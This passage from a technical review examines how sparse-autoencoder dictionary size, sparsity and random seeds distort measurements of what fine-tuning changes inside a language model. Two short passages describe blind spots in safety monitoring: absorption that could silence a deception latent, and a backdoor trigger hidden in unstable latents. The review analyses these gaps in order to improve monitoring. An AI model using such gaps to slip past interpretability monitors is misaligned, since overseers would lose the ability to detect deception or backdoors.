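4. Treat each set of linked latents as a group, and replace the smaller dictionary's members with the larger dictionary's members.

They chose the threshold by adding latents one at a time. On GPT-2, adding a latent with a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce reconstruction error, while adding a more similar one tended to increase it.

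In the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) were novel compared with the smallest. Adding them all to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, about half the gap between the two dictionaries' errors. One novel latent fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smallest dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent fires than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger dictionary. If fine-tuning changed how the model represents "make sure", much of the change would probably appear in the smallest dictionary's reconstruction error.

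For comparison, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold when both dictionaries were the same size, although agreement between seeds falls as dictionaries grow. The threshold is less reliable. Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4 for Gemma, which allows matching directions to be up to 66 degrees apart. A "reconstruction latent" there may only loosely resemble any latent in the smaller dictionary.

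Many directions persist across dictionary sizes. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports that, in the early layers of a model trained on molecules, over 80% of a smaller dictionary's latents had a counterpart in a larger one with a similarity above 0.9. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) requires a match above 0.7 in every larger dictionary of a series. In its Gemini experiments, 59% of latents passed with a source dictionary size of 512, 73% with 4,096 and 49% with 32,768. With less sparse source dictionaries of the same sizes, the shares fell to 43%, 59% and 39%.

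### The "Einstein" latent

Some of the reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, as if the larger dictionary had combined them. This doesn't fit the tree that feature splitting suggests, in which each broad latent divides into narrower ones. To examine this, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another dictionary's directions instead of a model's activations. It rewrote each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary using an average of four "meta-latents" from a set of 2,304.

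A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. If fine-tuning strengthened the model's representation of German things, the Einstein latent's activation could rise even if nothing about Einstein had changed.

The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which supports the view that large dictionaries combine what small ones represent separately. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini could pick that latent out of five with 73% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy, because the other four latents were random and the general topic would often be enough to identify the right one. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Its size is also a choice, so a meta-SAE of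 a different size could divide the Einstein latent differently. The evidence that large dictionaries contain non-atomic latents is stronger than the evidence for any particular list of parts.

### One change in two dictionaries

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why an SAE would combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and uses two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary has nine latents, one for each combination, and uses only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary's solution, although the model has only six features.

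Suppose that, in the same example, the six features have perpendicular directions of length one and a strength of 1 when present, and that all nine combinations are equally common. Fine-tuning then raises the strength of "square" to 1.5.

In the small dictionary, the "square" latent rises by 0.5 on a third of the inputs, an average rise of 0.17 over all inputs, and no other latent changes. In the large dictionary, the direction for "blue square" is (blue + square)/√2, so that latent's strength rises from (1 + 1)/√2 = 1.41 to (1 + 1.5)/√2 = 1.77. This happens on one input in nine, for an average rise of 0.04, and the latents for red and green squares rise by the same amount. If the encoder's thresholds keep all other latents off, half the squared length of the change goes into the reconstruction error, because each active direction mixes colour and shape.

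Now add a feature for italic type that has its own latent in both dictionaries, and suppose fine-tuning raised its average strength by 0.10:

| | Small dictionary (7 latents) | Large dictionary (10 latents) |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that rose | 2 | 4 |
| Share of the dictionary that rose | 29% | 40% |
| Top latent by average rise | "square" (0.17) | "italic type" (0.10) |
| Share of risen latents that involve shape | 50% | 75% |

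The model and inputs are the same in both columns. The large dictionary doubles the number of changed latents, ranks a different feature first, and makes shape look more prominent. The category shares also depend on how someone classifies "blue square". If it counts as a colour, three of the four changed latents are about colour, even though fine-tuning changed no colour.

A larger dictionary can also give a shorter list of changed latents. If fine-tuning had strengthened both components on blue squares only, the large dictionary would show one and the small dictionary would show two, "blue" and "square".

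Using a threshold can also make the result depend on dictionary size. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores each latent separately and counts how many pass a threshold. A smaller share passed for Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents, than for Gemma-2-9B, with 16,384. The paper suggests splitting as one explanation, since two latents that divide a direction between them each get a lower score, and both may fail where a single latent would have passed. It did not test this by changing the dictionary size on one model.

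Researchers often choose a size by other criteria. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a model-diffing study of medical image segmentation, tried dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the activations and chose the middle size for its balance of reconstruction, interpretability and dead latents (those that never fire). This is a reasonable way to get a readable dictionary, but it doesn't determine whether a change to "square" should count once or three times.

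### When a specific latent absorbs a general one

Absorption can reverse the apparent direction of a change. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied absorption using the first letter of a word, a property whose correct value is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B two solved examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and trained a linear probe for each letter. They then looked for Gemma Scope latents that tracked the same letters.

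In one layer-3 dictionary, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. It fired on most of them but not on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

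Zeroing latent 1085 affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085. The model was still using the information that "short" starts with S, but it had moved to a latent whose label concerns one word.

The sparsity penalty favors this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for whatever is specific to "short", both of length one and perpendicular. As with legal language and politeness, a single latent for the combination, with direction (s + t)/√2, incurs a smaller penalty than two separate latents (1.41 rather than 2), provided that the general "starts with S" latent stays off. In an experiment with four artificial features, the SAE learned this solution when one feature occurred only alongside another. It recovered all four perfectly when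 they occurred independently.

Ordinary splitting is easier to handle than absorption. Another dictionary had separate latents for words starting with lowercase and uppercase L, and a researcher who finds both can use them together. With absorption, the general latent has exceptions that are missing from its label. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones.

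Suppose a token's activation is s before fine-tuning, so the general latent fires at 1. Fine-tuning adds the specific component t, making the activation s + t. The specific latent now fires at 1.41 and the general latent drops to 0. The list of changes will show the general feature disappearing, although the activation contains as much s as before. A probe along s would read 1 before and after fine-tuning, as would the general latent in a smaller dictionary that lacks the specific one.

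This could matter for safety monitoring. If the general latent represents deception and a more specific one represents false invoices, fine-tuning a model on fraudulent bookkeeping could stop the deception latent from activating on the texts where a monitor needs it.

Comparing decoder directions may not reveal the problem. In the artificial experiment, the general latent's decoder direction matched the true feature perfectly, and only its encoder had learned the exception. Stitching would therefore match this latent with one that fires on every example. Researchers also need to compare which examples each latent fires on.

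In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues attribute splitting and absorption to SAEs assigning latents inconsistently across inputs. They propose an extra training term to make the assignments more consistent. Even if the term works well, it won't correct lists that researchers have already made with older dictionaries.

### The wrong sparsity level

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ in L0, the average number of latents they use at once. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice, to be traded off against reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct range of L0 for a given model and dictionary size, and that an SAE outside that range learns the wrong directions.

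The researchers first created data from five perpendicular features, with an average of two active at a time. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each included some of the first feature's direction, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the four latents included a negative amount of that direction.

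If the encoder mixes the features in the same way, strengthening only the first feature will make all five latents rise when the correlations are positive. If the correlations are negative, one latent will rise and the other four will tend to fall. In both cases, a researcher would report several changes even though only one feature changed.

Reconstruction error can't be used to detect the mistake, because a dictionary with the wrong directions can have a lower error than one with the correct directions. In a larger experiment, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary containing the correct directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0.

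On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, probes using a few latents worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the two Gemma dictionaries in the stitching experiments had L0s of 43 and 42. Some apparent effects of dictionary size may therefore be due to too much sparsity. But the evidence for a single correct L0 is weaker in real models than in artificial data. In one layer of Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's measure of mixing barely changed over a wide range of L0, and they suspect that the best L0 differs between latents.

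### Why training produces splitting and absorption

Shi and colleagues give an example in which a random dictionary with 1,000 latents scores better on the training objective than the best dictionary with two, so splitting can improve the score without finding any new features. They also show that absorption lowers the loss within a simple family of dictionaries, but caution that this doesn't prove the best dictionary overall shows absorption.

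Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a more general argument. He derives conditions that the latents must satisfy if no small adjustment can improve the objective. The simplest applies to any two latents, d and e. Let θ be the angle between their directions. Let M be the highest strength that e reaches while d is off, divided by e's average strength over all inputs. Then

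1 − cos θ ≤ M

Suppose d stands for "dog" and e for "labrador". Every labrador is a dog, so e never fires while d is off, and M is 0. The condition then requires cos θ to be 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" if "dog" fires on every labrador.

Training can avoid the conflict by splitting "dog" into breeds that never occur together. It can also keep a "dog" latent that stays off for labradors, which is called absorption. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting where one category is "none of the others". So if a dictionary has no general "dog" latent, that isn't evidence that the model lacks the general concept.

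With enough latents, splitting continues much further. Whenever an activation uses two latents with different directions, a new latent pointing along their weighted sum would lower the sparsity penalty in the same way. In the limit, the best dictionary has a separate latent for every distinct direction in the data, measured from the decoder's constant term. New latents stop helping only when the reconstruction error on every input is below a level set by the sparsity penalty.

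Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on a GPT-2 SAE with 24,576 latents. On the kind of web text used for training, he found no violations among 14 million pairs. When he applied the same SAE, which was trained on layer 8, to other layers, he found 22 violating pairs at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4. When he tested it on other text, he found none in English Wikipedia but some in French, German and code.

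A latent's role can change on French text. One latent responds to foreign phrases such as "Le Monde Diplomatique" in English web text. On French text, it fires so widely that other latents, including one for "as" and "like", fire only when it does. This creates a hierarchy that the training data did not contain. A researcher using this dictionary to measure a model's shift towards French could find a large rise in "foreign phrases in English text".

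Fine-tuning can also move activations away from the data on which a dictionary was trained, so the test could help check whether a frozen dictionary still fits. Dorrell did not try it on fine-tuned models. Passing would be weak evidence of a good fit. At layer 10, only three pairs failed, even though the SAE's error was larger than the error from always predicting the average activation. The theory describes an ideal dictionary with a standard sparsity penalty and no restriction from the encoder, so real SAEs can depart from it, especially those with other designs.

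### Features that need more than one direction

A dictionary may also gain latents without capturing new features if some features are not single directions. For example, the days of the week can form a circle in activation space. An SAE can cover such a feature, called a feature manifold, with many latents that each represent a small part of it.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as dividing N latents among features. The i-th most common feature occurs at a rate proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature given n latents falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, the SAE's loss falls more from covering common manifolds more finely, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1,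 ten times as many latents would find about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Dividing a feature among more latents would make the same change look larger. Suppose fine-tuning rotates a circular feature by 15 degrees. If eight latents divide the circle equally, each covers 45 degrees, and a third of the points move to a different latent. With 24 latents, each covers 15 degrees, and every point moves to a different latent.

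It is unclear how much this happens in practice. Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs kept adding latents to artificial manifolds when every point was equally far from the centre. When the distance varied, as it would if the feature could be stronger or weaker, the benefit of adding latents levelled off at about two per dimension. They consider varying distances more realistic. They also found few latents with nearly identical directions in Gemma Scope, whereas an SAE that used many latents to cover a low-dimensional manifold should have many.

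### When comparisons under identical settings hold

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, offer a reply to the concern about size. They estimate a network's number of "effective features" from each latent's share p of the total latent strength:

F = e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p

F is 6 if six latents have equal shares, and close to 1 if one latent has nearly all the strength. Rare latents add little to F, so one dictionary for Pythia-70M had 21,000 active latents but about 5,600 effective features.

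Bereska and colleagues tested the measure, F, on small networks that solved three parity problems of four bits each, a task that limits the number of meaningful features. The dictionaries ranged from 32 to 1,024 latents. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew, although a penalty of 10 suppressed features entirely. With a penalty of 0.01, F kept growing. The researchers conclude that absolute counts depend on the SAE, but that comparisons between networks remain valid if the settings are identical.

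The coloured shapes are an example of when this works. Without the italic feature, F is 6 in the small dictionary and 9 in the large one. Strengthening "square" from 1 to 1.5 lowers F to 5.92 and 8.95, because the total strength is less evenly divided. The number of features differs between the dictionaries, but F falls slightly in both.

Dictionary size can also determine whether F changes between models. Suppose a second model, given the same inputs, represents every square as blue, every circle as red and every triangle as green. This model still uses all six features, but in only three combinations. With identical settings in each comparison, F stays at 6 for the small dictionary, which still uses all six latents equally, but falls from 9 to 3 for the large one, which now uses only three.

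A plateau doesn't remove this ambiguity. Dorrell's theory predicts that new latents will stop helping once the reconstruction error is small enough relative to the penalty. A plateau therefore shows that enlarging the dictionary no longer helps at that penalty, and another penalty could produce a plateau at a different count. The parity task is also much simpler than language. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear whether a wider SAE discovers finer features or creates them.

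Their reply is strongest for a single total, such as whether one network uses more effective features than another, when the dictionaries are in the flat range and reconstruct both networks about equally well. It doesn't extend to a ranked list of named latents, because F can stay the same while every name on the list changes. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. For measuring change, reporting the results from every size would be more informative, since a rise that appears at only one size may come from the dictionary rather than the model.

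## Dictionaries trained from different random seeds

Two dictionaries can differ even if they have the same size, training text and settings. SAE training starts from random weights set by the seed and improves them in small steps. The training objective has many local optima, so a different start can lead to different directions with about the same reconstruction error. Retraining with a new seed is therefore a good test of basis dependence, because there is no reason to consider either dictionary more correct.

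### Matching the latents of two runs

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers have to pair latents across two runs before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent exactly one partner in the other dictionary and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7, which allows directions up to 46 degrees apart.

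The main test used two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained from different seeds on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M. The training data was the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. With seven more seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. This share fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30% of their latents.

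Many of the unmatched latents, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, have good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fires. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. If fine-tuning on legal text strengthened the citation latent, one researcher could report a precise, well-labelled change while another researcher's dictionary had no latent for it. On average, though, latents that appeared in dictionaries from more seeds had better labels.

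Agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents on each token, agreed less than SAEs trained with a penalty on latent strengths. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries were smaller and used the penalty, which helps explain why they found counterparts for 94% of latents.

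Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched latents between neighbouring layers of that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think that success probably depended on the shared seed. A shared seed should favour agreement, so agreement among these dictionaries is weak evidence that their directions belong to the model. For the same reason, the low overlap in where matched Gemma Scope latents fire (35 to 42%) is harder to dismiss.

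### Reappearance across 96 dictionaries

A comparison of two runs can't distinguish a latent that almost never returns from one that returns half the time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. They estimated a latent's reappearance probability as

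p = (number of other dictionaries with a decoder direction at a similarity of 0.7 or more) / 95

The mean was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and the researchers call these stable. About 10% reappeared in at most 5% and count as unstable. The matching rule ignores the encoder and lets several latents share a counterpart, so it is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's. Requiring one-to-one pairs made almost no difference.

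Reappearance across seeds also distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which automatic label scores can fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, but labels could still score highly. Heap and colleagues had already found that labels could score highly for random Pythia models.

Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of labels for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one responded to "no longer" and similar phrases.

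To find out how much the unstable latents matter, the researchers set randomly chosen latents to zero and measured the damage to reconstruction and to the model's text prediction. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in firing rates. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage.

The SAE's design had a large effect on stability:

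| SAE design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The penalty produced by far the most stable dictionary, but also the worst reconstruction. Dictionary size had no consistent effect, so Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries agree less across seeds does not always hold. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the share of unstable latents from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

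### The same plane with different axes

An unstable latent may still describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that dictionaries trained from different seeds often capture the same region of activation space but divide it differently.

Suppose activations have three entries. One feature points along the third axis, and many others point in different directions within the plane of the first two. The dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own. Seed A learns three directions in the plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while seed B learns three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both also learn the third axis. Any point in the plane lies between two neighbouring directions of either set, so both dictionaries can reproduce it exactly with at most two latents.

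The latents for the third axis match perfectly. In the plane, the closest directions from the two seeds are 60 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.5, so none counts as reappearing even though both seeds recovered the same plane.

Suppose fine-tuning moves the activation's component in the plane from (0, 0) to (1, 0). With seed A, the latent at 0 degrees rises by 1. With seed B, the latents at 60 and 300 degrees each rise by 1, because (0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0). The researcher using seed A will report one change and the researcher using seed B will report two, with no directions in common.

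Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 true directions, of which 20 lay in one plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25. The learned planes were much more alike across seeds than chance would predict.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. The main directions spanned by one seed's unstable latents accounted for a second seed's unstable latents almost as well as the second seed's own main directions did. But these latents spread over far more than a plane. Their effective rank, a count of dimensions that gives little weight to barely used ones, was roughly 450 to 500, or 59 to 65% of the 768 available dimensions. Even a random 500-dimensional subspace would contain 65% of the squared length of a random direction. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't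 prove that every unstable latent arises in this way.

### Measuring a change with several seeds

The length of a change within a subspace doesn't depend on the axes, as with the 45-degree rotation of the (1, 1) example. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and Δ is the change in the activation, this length is ‖UᵀΔ‖, which is 1 for both seed A and seed B.

The drawback is that a plane has no label. But the part of the change that lies in the plane, UUᵀΔ, is also the same for both seeds. Researchers could label this vector directly by finding the texts whose activations point most strongly along it, or by comparing it with a probe.

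Pooling latents keeps the ranked list. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates, selected the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probability, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had a higher average label score (0.850 against 0.818), but did slightly worse on two tests of targeted edits. The brief training also made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help reduce reconstruction error.

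A check that takes less compute is to train one more dictionary and drop every latent without a counterpart in it. Since unstable latents reappear in at most 5% of runs, this should remove at least 95% of them on average. It would also remove some latents that reappear in only half of runs.

Unstable latents can matter to a measurement even if removing them does little damage on average. The masking test removed them at random and averaged over ordinary text, where they are almost always off. The changes made by fine-tuning aren't random. Suppose fine-tuning installs a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular string of characters appears. Unstable latents often respond to rare strings, so the change could be concentrated in them. A latent for the trigger would barely affect average performance but could fire on every prompt that contains the trigger. A list restricted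 to stable latents should therefore also include how much of the change lies outside them.

### One useful decomposition or an attainable standard

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are a useful way to divide up activation space, but shouldn't be expected to form a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. Some researchers had hoped to list every feature of a model and then check safety properties, such as whether it will ever lie. That plan depends on there being a single correct list. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, agreement between seeds fell as dictionaries grew, and every run missed some latents with good labels. On this view, a second seed's list of changes adds to the first rather than refuting it.

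Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They argue that good training choices can make consistency between runs high, and that researchers should report it alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They measure consistency as the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions after Hungarian matching. On Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, TopK SAEs scored 0.82, JumpReLU SAEs 0.49 and SAEs with the usual penalty 0.47. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, TopK SAEs scored 0.79.

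A score of 0.8 is the average similarity of the matched pairs, not the share of latents that the dictionaries have in common. The average is 0.8 if every pair has a similarity of 0.8 and passes the 0.7 threshold, but also if half the pairs have a similarity of 1.0 and the other half, at 0.6, fail. In one pair of TopK dictionaries from Song and colleagues' Pythia experiments, 83% of matched latents had a similarity above 0.58. Paulo and Belrose's 42% came from a different part of the model, with twice as many latents and a matching rule that also covered the encoder, so the two results contradict each other less than they appear to. Song and colleagues also chose the sparsity setting that gave each design its best score, which is a fair way to show what is attainable but doesn't estimate what a typical published dictionary achieves.

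The two groups disagree more directly about design. Song and colleagues rank TopK SAEs well above SAEs trained with the usual penalty, while Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues find the reverse. Latents that rarely or never fire may explain part of this disagreement. Song and colleagues include these latents in their score, and their penalty-trained SAEs had many of them, often with similarities near zero. A latent that never fires can't appear on a list of changes, so it would make sense to leave such latents out of the score when measuring change.

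The theoretical case for consistency is strongest for TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem by which two dictionaries must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale, if four conditions hold: exactly k latents are active, the reconstruction is nearly perfect, the encoder recovers any code from the activation that code produces, and the data contain enough combinations of latents. Real SAEs have substantial reconstruction error, and nobody can check the condition on the data directly.

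Their artificial data also show that runs can disagree without being badly wrong. When they used an SAE with 160 latents to recover 80 true directions, its best matches had an average similarity of 0.95 to those directions. The similarity between runs was only 0.77, because the spare latents allowed several acceptable solutions.

On Pythia, the most frequently active latents had an average similarity of 0.96 between seeds, and the rarest had 0.51. Similar directions also had similar labels. When another language model rated how well two labels agreed, pairs of latents with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and those below about 0.11 averaged 1.7. A change in a common latent is therefore more likely than a change in a rare one to have a recognisable counterpart in another run.

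Song and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't make a dictionary faithful to the model. For example, the dictionaries from every seed could have the same absorption and produce the same misleading drop.

### Similar directions with different codes

Two encoders can use the same directions and still produce different codes for the same change, so matching directions isn't enough for a measurement that compares codes. For example, the change (1, 1) had infinitely many exact codes in a dictionary with directions a, b and c. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a more general version, in which two SAEs with the same dictionary and equally accurate reconstructions activate different latents on some inputs.

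They found that SAEs trained from different seeds agreed much more in their directions than in their codes. For TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents trained on Pythia-160M, the average direction similarity between seeds was 0.81. To compare codes, they divided the number of matched latents active in both codes by the number active in at least one, for each input. This ratio averaged 0.40, which corresponds to about 23 shared latents when each code has 40 active.

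They aimed to make SAEs identifiable, meaning that every training run yields nearly the same directions and codes. They made three cumulative changes to the TopK design. First, they allowed negative strengths, so that one latent could replace two that point in opposite directions. They then penalised overlap between the directions of latents that are likely to be active together. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines the code over five steps.

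On artificial data with independent random directions, the three changes together raised the overlap of active latents from 0.11 to 0.997. The results on Pythia were mixed:

| Version | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative strengths | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With overlap penalty added | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
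| With five-step encoder added | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

The complete version had the lowest reconstruction error and the lowest agreement between seeds. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution, since the encoder can clearly produce good reconstructions. So far, only the first change clearly improves code agreement on language-model activations, and it slightly increases error.

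Nelson and colleagues consider identifiability a minimum requirement for some uses. They argue that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms inside a model, they can't both be correct. This is a good objection to treating one run's latents as the parts the model computes with, but it applies less to Paulo and Belrose, who don't make that claim.

### Longer training and more data

Some disagreement may come from stopping training too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their similarity then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level.

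Random directions score about 0.30 here, because the best match among many of them is always somewhat similar. A raw similarity score is hard to interpret without this baseline. Early training scores can also be misleading. When Liu restarted latents that had stopped firing, similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below the level seen without restarts.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason to train on more data if reproducible latents are the goal. The diminishing returns it reports are mainly in reconstruction. The paper uses Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to compare SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens of activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matched latents rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction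 was already close to the reference at 25 million.

However, these figures may not measure agreement between seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. If they did, independent seeds might agree even less.

Longer training probably won't remove the problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, though the stable share was still rising slowly. Paulo and Belrose's 42% came from SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the main explanation. Researchers should keep training after reconstruction levels off, but they will still need a second seed to see which latents recur.

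### Massive activations at the top of the ranking

The latents that seem most important can be the least reproducible. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much worse the model predicted text when they set each one to zero. On GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

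They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. These values can make activations vary mostly along one direction, the first principal component. This component accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they tested.

Suppose this direction is (1, 0) and a token's activation is (10, 0). One latent along (1, 0) can reproduce it with a strength of 10. Two latents along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 can also reproduce it exactly, with strengths of 7.07 each, because their sideways parts cancel. Training a TopK SAE does not favor the single latent if there is room for both. In a real model, the sideways parts can point in hundreds of other directions, so each seed can produce a different set of latents. Removing the first of the two latents leaves (5, −5), which has a large sideways error. Delisle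 and Tan found that such errors caused most of the damage in the four models they checked.

A penalty on strengths favours the single latent, since 10 is less than 14.14. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction barely changed.

They also offer two repairs that keep the TopK objective. Researchers can remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output, which raised top-50 agreement in the affected models from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. With an existing dictionary, researchers can omit from the ranking any latents that partly align with this direction, which gave top-50 agreement of 77.5–96%. Neither repair makes the whole dictionary reproducible. Agreement across all latents stayed between 44 and 68% even with the dominant direction removed.

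The problem doesn't affect every model or ranking. The two Gemma 2 models had top-50 agreement of 87% and 92% without any repair. Replacing a latent's strength with another of its own nonzero values, rather than with zero, gave top-50 agreement of 83% on GPT-2 but only 27.5% on Pythia-1.4B.

Delisle and Tan ranked latents by the effect of removing them, not by how much fine-tuning changed them, but ranking by change could have the same weakness. If fine-tuning moves the activation from (10, 0) to (11, 0), each of the two latents rises by 0.71. These two would rank above an ordinary latent that rises from 0 to 0.5, even though they are specific to one seed. One could detect this by checking how much of the measured change lies along the dominant direction.

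Crosscoders also depend on the random seed. In crosscoders trained on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, only 3 to 4% of the top 50 latents recurred across seeds. Removing the dominant direction from both inputs raised that share to 83 to 93%.

Massive activations also undermine the usual test of whether two dictionaries are equally good. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Two dictionaries with nearly identical scores could therefore differ greatly in how well they capture the variance outside that direction.

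### Recurring roles in a neutrino model

Researchers can also compare what latents do, without requiring their directions to match. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT, which estimates the direction of neutrinos from light pulses in the IceCube detector in Antarctica. They trained four dictionaries of 1,024 latents from different seeds, and each explained about 99.4% of the variance.

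The detector records the brightness of each event and flags pulses that are more likely to be noise, so the researchers could test a latent's role without relying on a verbal label. A latent had to distinguish two kinds of events on new data, and still do so when the events were similar in other respects, such as total charge and number of pulses. The researchers repeated the search and the tests in every dictionary.

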